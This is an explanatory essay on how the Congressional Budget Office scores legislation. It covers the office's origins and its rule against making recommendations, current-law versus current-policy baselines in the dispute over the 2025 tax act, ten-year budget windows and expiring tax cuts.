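# Value choices in Congressional Budget Office scoring, and what they imply for an AI advisor's default assumptions

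## What does the Congressional Budget Office do, and why does it make no recommendations?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is an agency of the United States Congress that estimates how proposed laws would affect federal spending, revenue and deficits. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), CBO has about 270 staff, mostly economists and policy analysts, and typically publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year. It does not advise Congress to pass or reject bills. Its estimates still rest on assumptions about what would happen without the bill, how many years to count and how people will respond, and changing those assumptions can make the same bill look expensive or free. Anyone who answers policy questions has to make similar assumptions, including an AI system asked whether the country can afford a tax cut.

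### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

Congress created CBO in the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend, but by the early 1970s the president held most of the information. He proposed the only budget that covered the whole government, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for him, supplied the figures. Congress wrote its tax and spending bills in separate committees and had no procedure for looking at the total. *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024) describes how the conflict reached a crisis under President Nixon, who signed appropriations bills and then refused to spend money on programs he opposed, a practice called impoundment. Nixon signed the act on July 12, 1974, a month before he resigned.

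The act also created a Budget Committee in each chamber and a yearly budget resolution, in which Congress sets targets for total spending and revenue. CBO works first for the Budget Committees, then for the committees that handle appropriations and taxes, and then for all other committees as time allows. It has no duty to work for individual members, though its analysts help them when they can.

The House and the Senate disagreed about what they had created. Robert Reischauer, later CBO's third director, compared the House's idea of the office to a manhole. Congress would drop a bill in, and twenty minutes later a hand would pass up a piece of paper with the cost on it. The Senate wanted an office that also analyzed policy. Each chamber had its own candidate for director, and the appointment stalled for months. The Senate's candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, took office on February 24,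 1975. In her remarks for Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin credited her appointment to a scandal over an exotic dancer. She said it opened the way to a compromise by ending the career of Wilbur Mills, a powerful committee chairman.

### What a score is

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, apart from appropriations bills. In Washington the usual word for such an estimate is a score. It is the estimated change in federal spending, revenue and deficits that the bill would cause, measured against a baseline, which is CBO's projection of spending and revenue without the bill. The score adds up the changes over a budget window, usually ten years:

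score = the sum, over years 1 to 10, of (deficit with the bill − deficit in the baseline)

Suppose the baseline shows a deficit of $1,000 billion in each year of a ten-year window. A bill creates a benefit that costs $30 billion a year and a fee that raises $10 billion a year. The deficit would then be $1,020 billion a year, $20 billion above the baseline, so the bill's score is a cost of $200 billion over the ten years.

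If an unforeseen recession pushes the deficit to $1,300 billion a year, the bill still costs $200 billion, provided that the recession does not change who claims the benefit or who pays the fee. The recession raises the deficit by the same amount with or without the bill. A score can therefore be a good guide to a bill even when the baseline is a bad forecast. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005, goes further in the Statecraft interview *How to Forecast the American Budget*, saying that scores are not forecasts at all and that their main purpose is to rank proposals correctly by cost. For that reason, CBO normally keeps one baseline through a round of legislation, even when newer data would improve the forecast.

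A bill's score depends on what the baseline contains. If the baseline already included the $30 billion benefit, the fee would be the only new item in the bill, and the same text would score as a saving of $100 billion.

The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a congressional committee, produces the estimates for most tax bills. Under the U.S. Code, CBO must use only JCT's estimates for legislation on income, estate and gift, excise and payroll taxes. CBO makes its own estimates for customs duties and for most fees and fines. Many large bills need estimates from both. For the climate and energy parts of the 2022 reconciliation act, for example, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants. JCT relies on CBO's baseline, so both sets of estimates start from the same projection.

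### Why the number has force

CBO's estimates are advisory and cannot stop a bill by themselves, but they can affect its progress through Congress's budget rules. A budget resolution limits what committees may spend. If a bill exceeds the limit, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that can block the bill unless the chamber waives the rule. The Budget Committees decide which figures count when Congress applies these rules, and they generally rely on CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT).

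The score matters most in reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets certain bills pass the Senate by simple majority. A minority of senators can normally hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, which takes 60 votes to overcome. The Budget Act prevents this by limiting debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours. In exchange, the bill has to fit instructions that set how far each committee may change spending or revenue, and the score shows whether it does. The instructions can permit a larger deficit or require a smaller one. Joyce finds that most reconciliation bills since 1996 have increased deficits, although Congress had used the procedure mainly to reduce them before.

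Reconciliation bills must also satisfy the Byrd rule, which Senator Robert Byrd proposed in 1985 to keep unrelated legislation out of them. It excludes changes to Social Security, provisions that raise deficits after the years the bill covers, and provisions whose budgetary effect is only incidental to their purpose. The Senate Parliamentarian advises on what the rule excludes, and senators almost always accept the advice. A provision can have a budgetary effect and still be excluded. In 2021, for example, the rule kept out an increase in the federal minimum wage that CBO had estimated would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits. The drafters of the 2017 tax law, like those of several earlier tax laws, set many of its tax cuts to expire so that they would comply with the ban on raising later deficits.

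One might think that committees defer to CBO simply because they respect it. An old comparison suggests otherwise. Since the early 1980s CBO has also estimated what federal bills would cost state and local governments. In CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990), the agency admitted that these figures had little or no effect on legislation, probably because they placed no binding limit on anyone. The same office was producing both kinds of estimate, often for the same bills, and Congress changed its drafts only for the kind that its rules enforced. (In 1995 Congress created a point of order against bills that lack a statement of such costs.)

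Enforcement also explains why a score is a point estimate, a single figure for an uncertain quantity. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, told a House committee that a score is almost always the midpoint of a range and has almost no chance of being exactly right. But he could not see how Congress would enforce a limit against a cost "somewhere between X and Y". He also expected supporters of a bill to quote the low end of any range and opponents to quote the high end.

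The score has most of its influence before CBO publishes it. Committee staff bring drafts to CBO in private, get a preliminary estimate, and change the bill if the estimate is too high. Some critics have been suspicious because published estimates often exactly match what a bill's sponsors had promised. Joyce answers that lawmakers keep adjusting a bill until CBO's estimate reaches their target, according to a Brookings summary of his work (2016).

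Joyce's main example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance coverage. President Obama had said that he would not sign a health bill that added to the deficit, and a former Senate staffer whom Joyce quotes said that this pledge "handed CBO the keys". In December 2008, CBO had already published a guide to how it would treat the main elements of a health reform, along with a volume of options and their costs. Drafters could therefore work toward a good score from the beginning. Joyce believes that they shaped many provisions of the final law around how CBO would score them, which suggests that CBO can have considerable influence over a law without recommending anything.

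### Where the rule against recommendations came from

CBO says it makes no recommendations because choosing between policies requires "value judgments that the agency does not and should not make".

The rule against making recommendations did not begin as a legal restriction. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties and functions*, the office's primary duty is to give the Budget Committees information that helps them do their work. The 1974 act also called for an annual report on national budget priorities, with alternative ways of allocating the money and an account of how each would meet major national needs. The act did not ask the office to choose among these alternatives, but a director who wanted to name the best one could have found some room in that language. Rivlin recalled that the act included little about CBO and that there was almost no legislative history to clarify it.

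Joyce, who worked at CBO in the early 1990s and later wrote a book about it, traces the rule against making recommendations to an organizational meeting that Rivlin held in March 1975. Holtz-Eakin also credits Rivlin with the rule. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin (2018) called her insistence on it her most important contribution to the office's nonpartisan credibility.

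In December 1975, the House and Senate negotiators on CBO's first appropriation told the office to take no position on any policy issue, since "debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials". CBO's 1990 profile stresses this instruction more than the later recollections do. The dates suggest that Rivlin chose the practice first and that appropriators then made it a condition of the office's existence. The instruction appeared in a conference report on a spending bill, so it was weaker than a prohibition in the Budget Act, but no director who depended on the next appropriation could have ignored it.

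The 1990 profile also gives a more practical argument than the one about value judgments. If CBO took a side on one budget question, people would accuse it of bias on the others, and it would become less useful to Congress. Rivlin had reason to worry about this because she had worked in Democratic administrations and at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that many members of Congress placed left of center, and Republicans doubted that she could be neutral. According to Joyce, they began to change their minds when CBO criticized the assumptions behind Democratic President Jimmy Carter's energy plan. A later dispute with the Reagan administration over its economic assumptions secured CBO's reputation for neutrality.

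Unlike CBO, California's Legislative Analyst routinely took positions on policy, as the profile notes, and so did the General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office. In 1990, CBO guessed that the audit agency's size and its head's long tenure protected it from the pressure that CBO felt. So an agency that serves a legislature can recommend policies and survive. The case for CBO's rule is specific to an office that estimates the cost of each party's bills and has to keep working with both parties.

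CBO has made some recommendations, however. It has advised Congress to budget for several years at a time and to count federal loans by the subsidy they contain instead of by their cash flows. It also suggested a definition of the baseline that Congress wrote into a deficit-control law in 1985. CBO described these as technical matters within its professional expertise, though it conceded that some were quite controversial. People could dispute whether defining a baseline is purely technical.

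CBO gives Congress policy options but doesn't recommend any of them. In 1980 the House Budget Committee asked it for a list of ways to reduce the deficit, and the volume was so popular that CBO made it a regular publication, now issued every two years. Each edition collects options from many sources for cutting spending or raising revenue, and estimates how each would affect the budget over ten years. CBO's other reports often describe several ways to change a program, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Joyce thinks CBO should also avoid cost-benefit analysis of bills. He argues that benefits are hard to value in dollars and that such work would bring CBO very close to making recommendations. Telling readers that a bill's benefits exceed its costs more or less tells them to vote for it.

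### Who sets the conventions

In 1990 CBO wrote that there were virtually no written rules for scorekeeping and that committees often settled disputes by political compromise. Congress and its agencies have since written down many more rules, but the rules come from several sources. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, describes most of the arrangement in the table below as of March 2023.

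| Who decides | What they fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by statute | How to build the baseline; which bills need an estimate; the use of JCT's figures | Temporary tax cuts generally end on schedule in the baseline, while many expiring spending programs continue |
| The Budget Committees, CBO and OMB together, in 17 scorekeeping guidelines | How to count particular kinds of transaction | The treatment of a sale of government assets |
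| The House or the Senate, in its rules | What an estimate must contain | House rules have at times required the effects of a bill on the whole economy |
| Both chambers, in a budget resolution | How to treat a named policy | A transfer from general funds to the Highway Trust Fund counts as new spending |
| The Budget Committees for CBO, and the tax committees for JCT | Guidance on how to prepare estimates | Whether CBO should replace its baseline after a shock such as the 2020 pandemic |
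| CBO and JCT, by their own practice | What everyone else has left open | Most estimates hold the size of the economy fixed; CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes |

The last row covers a lot, because analysts can't look up in a statute or guideline how many people will claim a new benefit. Rivlin told Congress in 2018 that CBO's staff often have to reason by analogy, from fragmentary data about programs that only vaguely resemble the one in the bill. Holtz-Eakin's example is the federal backstop for terrorism insurance. His staff had to estimate the cost of an attack without knowing when or where it would happen or what weapon would be used. They read the research on how often terrorist attacks occur and, with no model to use, made a judgment, which became a score like any other.

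## Compared with what? How does the baseline decide what a bill costs?

In 2025 the choice of baseline changed the score of a single law by about $3.8 trillion. CBO estimated that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation law that cut both taxes and spending, would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to CBO's usual baseline, but reduce them by about $366 billion relative to a baseline set by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee. The two baselines treated 26 tax provisions that were about to expire differently.

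### What the 1985 act puts in the baseline

Congress, rather than CBO, decides most of what goes into CBO's baseline. The rules are in section 257 of the 1985 deficit-control act, and govinfo's *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act* (2025) gives the current text. In general, CBO must assume that laws on revenue and direct spending "operate in the manner specified in those laws". (Direct spending, such as Social Security benefits, continues without a yearly vote.) If Congress has cut income tax rates until December 31, CBO must project higher rates from January 1. This is called a current-law baseline, in which laws generally take effect and expire as written, with exceptions set by statute.

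The exceptions are large. Most spending programs that cost more than $50 million in the current year continue in the baseline even after the law authorizing them expires. Until 1997 the rule covered every program of that size, according to the legislative history in Budget Counsel's *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*. Congress then narrowed the rule and left the scoring of large new programs to the Budget Committees and OMB, which consult CBO.

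CBO must likewise assume that Congress will renew an excise tax at its current rate if the tax pays into a trust fund, as the taxes on gasoline and air travel do.

Section 257 also requires CBO to assume that entitlement programs, which owe benefits to everyone who qualifies, will have enough money to pay those benefits. In January 2025 CBO projected that Social Security's retirement trust fund would run out in 2033. By law the program could then pay out only what it collected, roughly a quarter less than the scheduled benefits. The baseline still shows the full benefits. CBO treats the Highway Trust Fund the same way, although it expected the fund's transit account to run out in 2027 and its highway account in 2028.

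CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), which followed a House hearing, puts a figure on each of these departures from current law in the January 2025 baseline:

| What CBO must assume | Effect on projected deficits, 2026–2035, before interest |
|---|---|
| Large expiring programs continue | +$1.8 trillion, of which food assistance (SNAP) is $1.1 trillion |
| Programs with exhausted trust funds pay in full | +$1.7 trillion, of which Social Security is $1.4 trillion |
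| Expiring excise taxes for trust funds continue | −$0.4 trillion |
| Total | +$3.1 trillion |

Annual appropriations, which pay for defense and most federal agencies, need a separate rule because Congress usually provides the money for one year at a time. Under a literal reading of current law, funding for the armed forces would end next October. Section 257 instead requires CBO to take the latest amounts and raise them for inflation, using a wage index for personnel costs and a price index for the rest. Without this rule, projected deficits would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller, and the projection would be of little use for predicting how much the government will borrow.

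Even with these adjustments, the baseline is not a forecast. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) calls it a neutral benchmark, the agency's best estimate of how the budget would develop if existing laws stayed the same. For example, a 2010 law requires automatic spending cuts if a year's new laws leave a net cost on OMB's running tally. Congress has passed later laws in past years to reduce or avoid such cuts, as CBO (2025) noted in a letter to senators, but the baseline does not assume it will do so again. CBO is less strict with federal agencies. When the administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically includes half of its estimated budgetary effect in the baseline because the final outcome is uncertain.

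The exceptions also affect scores. If a bill renews SNAP without changing it, the renewal costs nothing relative to the baseline, which already includes the program. In such cases CBO typically also reports the cost relative to current law without the exception, as it did for the 2018 farm bill, but committees normally work with the figure relative to the baseline.

### A tax cut that costs 360 or nothing

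Suppose a tax cut reduces revenue by 40 a year and will expire after the first year of a ten-year budget window. A bill would extend it for the other nine. In a current-law baseline, the tax cut ends on schedule, so the extension costs 9 × 40 = 360. In a current-policy baseline, chosen policies now in force continue past their legal expiry. If the tax cut is among them, the baseline already includes the lost revenue, so the extension costs 9 × (40 − 40) = 0.

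The table adds two other choices that Congress might make.

| What Congress does | Score under current law | Score under current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the tax cut expire | 0 | −360 |
| Extends half of it | +180 | −180 |
| Extends all of it | +360 | 0 |

In each row the government ends up with the same deficit whichever baseline CBO uses. The gaps between the rows are also the same, since extending all of the tax cut always costs 180 more than extending half. Either baseline therefore works for ranking proposals by cost, which Holtz-Eakin thinks is the main purpose of scores. But the choice of baseline changes which policy gets a score of zero. That matters a lot in Congress, because its rules depend on whether a bill increases deficits at all or by more than a fixed amount.

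The middle row resembles what happened at the end of 2012, when large tax cuts from 2001 and 2003 were about to expire. Republicans wanted to extend almost all of them, while Democrats wanted to end the cuts for people with high incomes. The final deal made most of the cuts permanent and let taxes rise for those with the highest incomes. Kamin argues in *Basing budget baselines*, a 2015 law review article, that the deal was best seen as a tax increase. But CBO measured the deal against current law and estimated that it would add nearly $4 trillion to deficits.

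### The two scores of 2025

Many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Marc Goldwein of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that argues for lower deficits, put the cost of extending them at $3.5 trillion or more, according to Thomson Reuters' *Tax Reform Scoring Tactic Risky, Say Experts*. Republicans wanted to make the cuts permanent through reconciliation, but under current law they faced two obstacles. The budget resolution allowed the Senate Finance Committee to add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits through 2034, and the Byrd rule excluded provisions that would raise deficits after 2034.

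The same budget resolution offered a way around both by authorizing the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham, to adjust the baseline for "current tax policy". According to the notes to a June 28 estimate by CBO (2025), JCT first estimated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act. CBO and JCT then measured the bill against a baseline that already included those extensions.

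Republicans also relied on a more general power in section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which has each chamber's Budget Committee supply the spending and revenue estimates used to enforce the act's limits in that chamber. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, argued that section 312 gave Graham authority "to determine baseline numbers for spending and revenue" (The Hill, *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*). On his reading, section 257 did not prevent this because it governs the baseline that CBO must build, while section 312 governs which numbers the Senate uses when a senator raises a point of order.

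This argument relies on a doubtful reading of "estimate". Estimating how much revenue a tax law will raise is different from assuming that Congress has passed another tax law. Graham's position was stronger because both chambers had adopted a budget resolution that explicitly mentioned current tax policy. But a budget resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the majority that wanted the tax cuts could also approve the baseline that counted them as free.

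Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO what the bill's tax title would do under the usual baseline. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), CBO's two-page letter of June 29, estimated that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034 and increase them in later years too. Two footnotes added that under the Senate's baseline, the title would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not increase them after 2034. The title passed both tests only under the Senate's baseline. CBO's director, who signed the letter, did not say which answer the Senate should use.

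The Senate changed the bill before passing it, so the June figures differ from the final ones. The bill became law on July 4, and no point of order stopped it. On July 21, CBO (2025) published its final tables using the current-law baseline. The final figures under the Senate's baseline appear in Accounting Today's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*.

| The law as enacted, 2025–2034 | Current law | Senate's baseline |
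|---|---|---|
| Change in revenue | −$4,486 billion | −$849 billion |
| Change in spending | −$1,091 billion | about −$1,215 billion |
| Change in deficits | +$3,394 billion | −$366 billion |

The spending figure in the last column is calculated from the other two. It differs from the current-law figure because some tax credits pay cash to people who owe little or no tax, and those payments count as spending in the budget. The law appears to save money in this column because the baseline already contains the extensions, so the score includes only the additional tax cuts, which are smaller than the spending cuts.

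The June 27 text reduced deficits by $508 billion against the Senate's baseline, and people sometimes attach that number to the final law. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) gives a reduction of $380 billion against the same baseline, but this leaves out Social Security and the Postal Service, which are off-budget. CBO's June table showed off-budget deficits rising by about $14 billion, and an increase of that size brings the reduction down to $366 billion.

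The baseline had its most lasting effect through the Byrd rule, which led Congress to make many of the 2017 tax cuts temporary. In 2025 the Senate's baseline already included extending those cuts into later years, so making them permanent did not count as raising deficits in those years.

### Does section 257 treat taxes and spending unequally?

The best argument for a current-policy baseline is that CBO already uses one for much of the budget. A family on food assistance (SNAP) and a family receiving a temporarily larger child tax credit both depend on Congress to renew a law. CBO scores the SNAP renewal as costing nothing but counts the full cost of renewing the larger credit. Foster's *Fair Tax Policy Requires a Fair Revenue Baseline*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, asked Congress to have CBO assume that expiring tax provisions continue, as it already does for expiring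 spending. A Tax Policy Center blog post also argued that the official baseline favors spending over tax cuts, noting that almost all the spending in it would vanish within a few years under a strict reading of current law.

Supporters can add that current policy is closer to what people expect. The Tax Foundation observed before the 2025 deadline that most taxpayers had heard little about the coming expirations and probably did not expect a large tax increase on January 1, 2026. A household whose tax rate stays the same is unlikely to feel that it has received a tax cut.

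The charge of unequal treatment accurately describes section 257. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which employs Goldwein, criticizes current-policy scoring, but even its *The Better Budget Process Initiative* finds some truth in the charge. CBO's baseline is also hard to defend as simply the law as written, because the exceptions add $3.1 trillion to projected deficits even without counting appropriations. That is not far short of the $3.8 trillion difference between the two 2025 scores.

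Opponents reply that Congress passed the tax cuts as temporary and paid a temporary price for them. The tax cut from the example shows what is at stake. Congress votes on it twice, first to create it for one year and later to extend it for nine. Let *b* be the revenue loss that scorekeepers assume for years 2 to 10 once the first law has passed. The two scores are then:

first law = 40 + *b*

extension = 360 − *b*

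The two scores add up to 400, the full ten-year cost, whatever the value of *b*. With a current-law baseline, *b* is 0, so the first vote costs 40 and the second costs 360. With a current-policy baseline, *b* is 360, so the first vote costs 400 and the second costs nothing. But if Congress switches from current law for the first vote to current policy for the second, the scores are 40 and 0, and neither includes the remaining 360. Real budget windows move forward between votes, so actual totals don't add up this neatly, but the 2017 and 2025 laws followed this pattern.

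This objection predates the 2025 dispute. When the Bush administration proposed a baseline that assumed its tax cuts would continue, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Argument Against Pay-As-You-Go for Tax Cuts Does Not Withstand Scrutiny* called the proposal an unprecedented gimmick. It would have let Congress make the cuts permanent without their full cost ever appearing in a score. In a later Tax Policy Center post, the blogger who had wanted to change the baseline accepted most of this objection, agreeing that if scorekeepers assume temporary tax cuts will last, they should score them as permanent when Congress first passes them. But the post noted that this is difficult because Congress does intend some tax cuts to be temporary.

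New spending programs should pass the same test. CBO testified in 2018 that its cost estimates follow the same principles as its baseline, so when scorekeepers expect a new program to continue, they should charge the law that creates it for the later years too. The oldest programs are an exception. Congress established food stamps, now SNAP, in 1964, eleven years before CBO opened, so no ten-year score ever included their full cost. Still, nobody in 1964 could have added an expiry date to improve a CBO score, while in 2017 the drafters chose expiry dates with the budget rules in mind. The unequal treatment is a good reason to amend section 257 before the next temporary tax cut passes, but a much weaker reason to change the method between the first vote and the second.

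Both sides also argued about precedent. House Budget Committee Democrats said that Congress had never officially directed CBO and JCT to score tax cuts against current policy, and that the 2012 deal, which some Republicans cited, had an official score based on current law. Presidents Bush and Obama had both used current-policy baselines in their budgets, according to American Action Forum's *When Current Law and Current Policy Meet*, which warned that these baselines can hide the cost of policies a president does not want to pay for. An ArcaMax feature, drawing on Kamin's research, dates CBO's own alternative projections to 2003. CBO still produces them on request. In April 2025, its *Projections of Deficits and Debt Under an Alternative Scenario for the Budget* (2025) estimated what would happen if parts of the 2017 act became permanent, in response to a question from Merkley. Such projections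 describe a likely future, but the Senate used its baseline to determine whether a bill complied with budget rules, and the earlier examples give little support for that use.

### The health-insurance credits as a test

The Affordable Care Act gives people tax credits toward the cost of health insurance. In 2021 Congress made these credits larger for two years, and in 2022 it extended the increase through 2025, so the increase was due to expire on the same day as the 2017 tax cuts. If the reason for using a current-policy baseline is that existing tax benefits should continue until Congress decides otherwise, it applies equally to the larger credits.

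The Senate's adjustment did not cover the enhanced health credits. CBO's notes describe the adjustment as an extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 act, and the credits come from later laws. Extending an expiring income tax cut was therefore free under the Senate's baseline, but extending the health credits would have counted as new cost. Goldwein estimated that adding other expiring provisions, such as the health credits, would raise the cost of the extensions from $3.5 trillion to $4 trillion.

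The bill's own new tax cuts raise a similar problem, because some were temporary and the Senate's baseline did not continue them past their expiry dates. In the June estimate, the tax title's yearly revenue loss shrinks from $251 billion in 2026 to $38 billion in 2030, partly because these cuts expire. In the same score, then, a temporary tax cut from 2017 counted as permanent while one from 2025 counted as temporary. House Budget Committee Democrats rightly called these assumptions internally inconsistent. A defender could answer that Congress had authorized an adjustment only for the 2017 act. That answers the legal question but abandons the argument from equal treatment, because a chairman who picks the provisions can make renewing any favored policy appear to cost nothing.

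Under a current-law baseline, extending either the 2017 tax cuts or the enhanced health credits adds to deficits. The $50 million rule does not cover the enhanced credits, because the underlying credits are permanent and only the increase expires. Democrats who insisted on a current-law baseline for the tax cuts therefore had to accept that their own preferred extension would cost money.

CBO estimated that the 2025 law would increase the number of people without insurance by 10 million in 2034. The baseline for that estimate assumes the enhanced premium tax credits expire, so the estimate leaves out people who lose coverage as a result. A critic may fairly say that Congress should have prevented those losses. But a critic who adds them to the law's effects, while calling the tax extensions a $3.5 trillion cost, is measuring coverage against current policy and deficits against current law.

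### Asking what the baseline is for

Kamin, who worked on economic policy in the Obama and Biden White Houses, thinks these disputes persist because people rarely say what a baseline should measure. He says a baseline can help Congress set its agenda, show the likely effects of a policy, hold politicians accountable, enforce budget targets, and let businesses and households plan. He then sorts baselines by what each holds constant. A current-law baseline holds the statutes constant, while a status quo baseline keeps taxes and public services as they are now. A "low attention" baseline shows what would happen if policymakers paid little attention to an area.

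Kamin himself usually prefers an expectations baseline, which reflects the law as it is expected to be. He means the best central estimate available, perhaps from nonpartisan experts at CBO and independent research groups, not what a particular politician expects. Ideally, it would be an average of the possible policies, weighted by their probability.

If there were an 80 percent chance that Congress would extend the tax cut in the example, the baseline would include 80 percent of the 360, so *b* would be 288. The first law would cost 328 and the extension 72, for the same total of 400. If Congress let the tax cut expire instead, that would count as a saving of 288, leaving the 40 that the first year cost. Drafters would gain little from an expiry date that nobody believed, and a tax cut likely to be temporary would still get a low score.

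Kamin concludes that scorekeepers should generally expect temporary tax cuts to continue. His proposed reform would raise the estimated cost of such cuts when Congress passes them and lower the estimated cost of extending them later. He meant it to apply to future tax cuts, but the Senate's baseline in 2025 gave the lower estimate to extensions of existing tax cuts that had never been scored at the higher cost.

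An expectations baseline would be hard for CBO to run. Its analysts would have to publish odds on votes by the legislators they work for, and each party would have an interest in those odds. The estimate could also influence the vote, because an extension that CBO thought likely would look cheap, making it more likely still. Kamin admits that finding the best projection is "no small feat", but he says less about these political difficulties. They may be the best practical reason for keeping the current-law baseline, which lets CBO score an extension without judging whether Congress will pass it.

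Most experts expect the government to pay its debts eventually, by raising taxes or cutting spending. An expectations baseline covering several decades would include those future decisions and so show no long-term shortfall, even though nobody had agreed which taxes to raise or what spending to cut. Kamin therefore proposes another measure, a "policy uncertainty" baseline, which shows how much policymakers have left unsettled.

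CBO's long-term projections show how much depends on such choices. In 2012, the scenario CBO emphasized had federal debt passing 250 percent of GDP by the 2040s. A year later, its main projection for 2040 was around 100 percent. Kamin attributes most of the change to different assumptions about future law rather than to anything policymakers had done in the meantime.

### After the 2025 act

Congress did not write the Senate's method into section 257. The text as amended through November 12, 2025 still requires the baseline to assume that expiring income tax cuts end on schedule. CBO has continued to report on that basis. Its *Legislation Enacted in the First Session of the 119th Congress*, published in March 2026, finds that the session's laws will add $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034.

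But the larger number had little effect on enforcement. Under the 2010 law on automatic spending cuts, the tax act's cost should have triggered cuts, and House Budget Committee Democrats had warned that Medicare would lose half a trillion dollars. In November 2025 Congress set the running tallies to zero in a spending law, so a White House (2026) report in January found that no cuts were necessary.

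After the 2025 act, CBO received a request that would move the baseline in the opposite direction. Representative Ben Cline asked it to estimate the cost of every departure from current law that section 257 requires, and to show what bills would cost without those departures. His request led to the $3.1 trillion breakdown above. If Congress adopted a baseline without them, renewing SNAP would score as a cost of about $1.1 trillion over ten years, just as renewing a temporary tax cut scores as a cost now.

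The choice of baseline no longer matters for the tax cuts that the 2025 act made permanent. They are now both current law and current policy, so a bill to repeal one of them would score as raising revenue on either baseline.

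## What does a score leave out, in years and in kinds of cost?

Even when everyone accepts the same baseline, someone has to decide how many years to add up and whose money to count. CBO's scores normally cover ten years and only the federal budget. They therefore leave out costs that come in year eleven or fall on a state government or a patient, however large those costs are.

### Why ten years

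Congress used to count savings one year at a time. The 1985 deficit-control act set annual deficit targets, which lawmakers could meet by selling assets or changing the timing of payments. The economist Alan Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, cites Reischauer's estimate that such one-time savings made up half of the deficit reduction under the targets.

In 1990 Congress replaced the targets with a pay-as-you-go rule, which required new tax and entitlement laws, taken together, not to raise deficits over a five-year period. Shifting a cost by a few months no longer helped much. But the period had a fixed end in 1995, so a law passed in fiscal year 1992 was tested over only four years. The Senate adopted its own ten-year rule in 1993, and both chambers adopted ten-year rules in 2007.

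This history doesn't establish ten years as the right length for the window. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011), a law review article, notes that the length has changed with political preferences. Republicans switched between five and ten years for the 2000 budget alone.

Any cutoff also favors bills whose costs come after it. In 1997 Congress created the Roth retirement account, which gives savers no deduction for their contributions but leaves the returns untaxed. With the older accounts, savers get the deduction first and pay tax on withdrawals later. Congress encouraged savers to move money from the old accounts to the new ones, which meant paying tax on it sooner, so the official estimate showed extra revenue within the window. According to Auerbach, the change permanently reduced the present value of tax revenue, which is what all the future payments are worth as a lump sum today.

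A delayed start has the same effect. Suppose a bill creates a fee that raises 8 a year from year one and a program that costs 10 a year from year five.

| | Fee revenue | Program cost | Change in deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Years 11–20 | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The bill scores as a saving of 20, because the first decade contains ten years of the fee and only six of the program. In every later year it adds 2 to the deficit. Critics of the Affordable Care Act objected to similar timing in its delayed start and its long-term care program.

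In reconciliation, the Byrd rule guards against bills that meet their budget target for ten years and then lose money indefinitely, which would defeat the target's purpose. A deficit of 2 in year eleven, which an ordinary score leaves out, can get the program removed from a reconciliation bill.

The drafters can solve the problem by ending both the fee and the program after year ten. As written, the bill then saves 20 and has no later effect. If the drafters expect a future Congress to renew the program, they have given up very little.

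### Tax cuts with an end date

Lawmakers used this workaround in 2001. Republicans might not have found 60 votes to overcome a Byrd rule objection to President George W. Bush's tax cuts, so they passed the cuts only for the ten-year window. The law phased out the federal estate tax by 2010 and brought it back in its old form in 2011.

Two years later, an expiry date let Congress fit a larger yearly tax cut under a ten-year limit. Republican leaders had agreed to cap the cut at $350 billion before settling what would be in it. Scorekeepers add up the yearly losses, so the cap allowed a cut of $35 billion a year for ten years or $70 billion a year for five. Auerbach explains that this made a large, short tax cut attractive to supporters, who could hope to extend it later. The cut that Congress passed expired about halfway through the ten years.

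Expiry dates had been a minor feature of tax law until then. Auerbach writes in *Red sails in the sunset* that in the 1990s they usually applied to small provisions that legislators wanted to look at again, such as the research credit. Kysar cites JCT staff lists showing 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010.

The 2017 tax law used both techniques by ending many of its cuts for individuals about two years before the window closed. Kysar's *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process* presents the law's many expiry dates and phase-ins as examples of how budget rules distort tax policy.

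The 2025 law made many of those cuts permanent but added new temporary ones, including tax breaks for overtime and tips that run through 2028. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) lists their costs as $89.6 billion and $31.7 billion respectively, or about $30 billion a year combined over four years. If Congress made both permanent and the yearly cost stayed the same, they would cost roughly another $180 billion by 2034, for a total of about $300 billion. The full cost of permanence would be higher, because an official estimate would also allow for wage growth and the law contains other temporary provisions.

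The score assumes that workers will lose these breaks in 2029, but they may not. Brookings' *Sunsets in the Tax Code* argued during the Bush years that letting a tax cut expire is probably harder than declining to pass a new one, so Congress has less freedom than the expiry date suggests.

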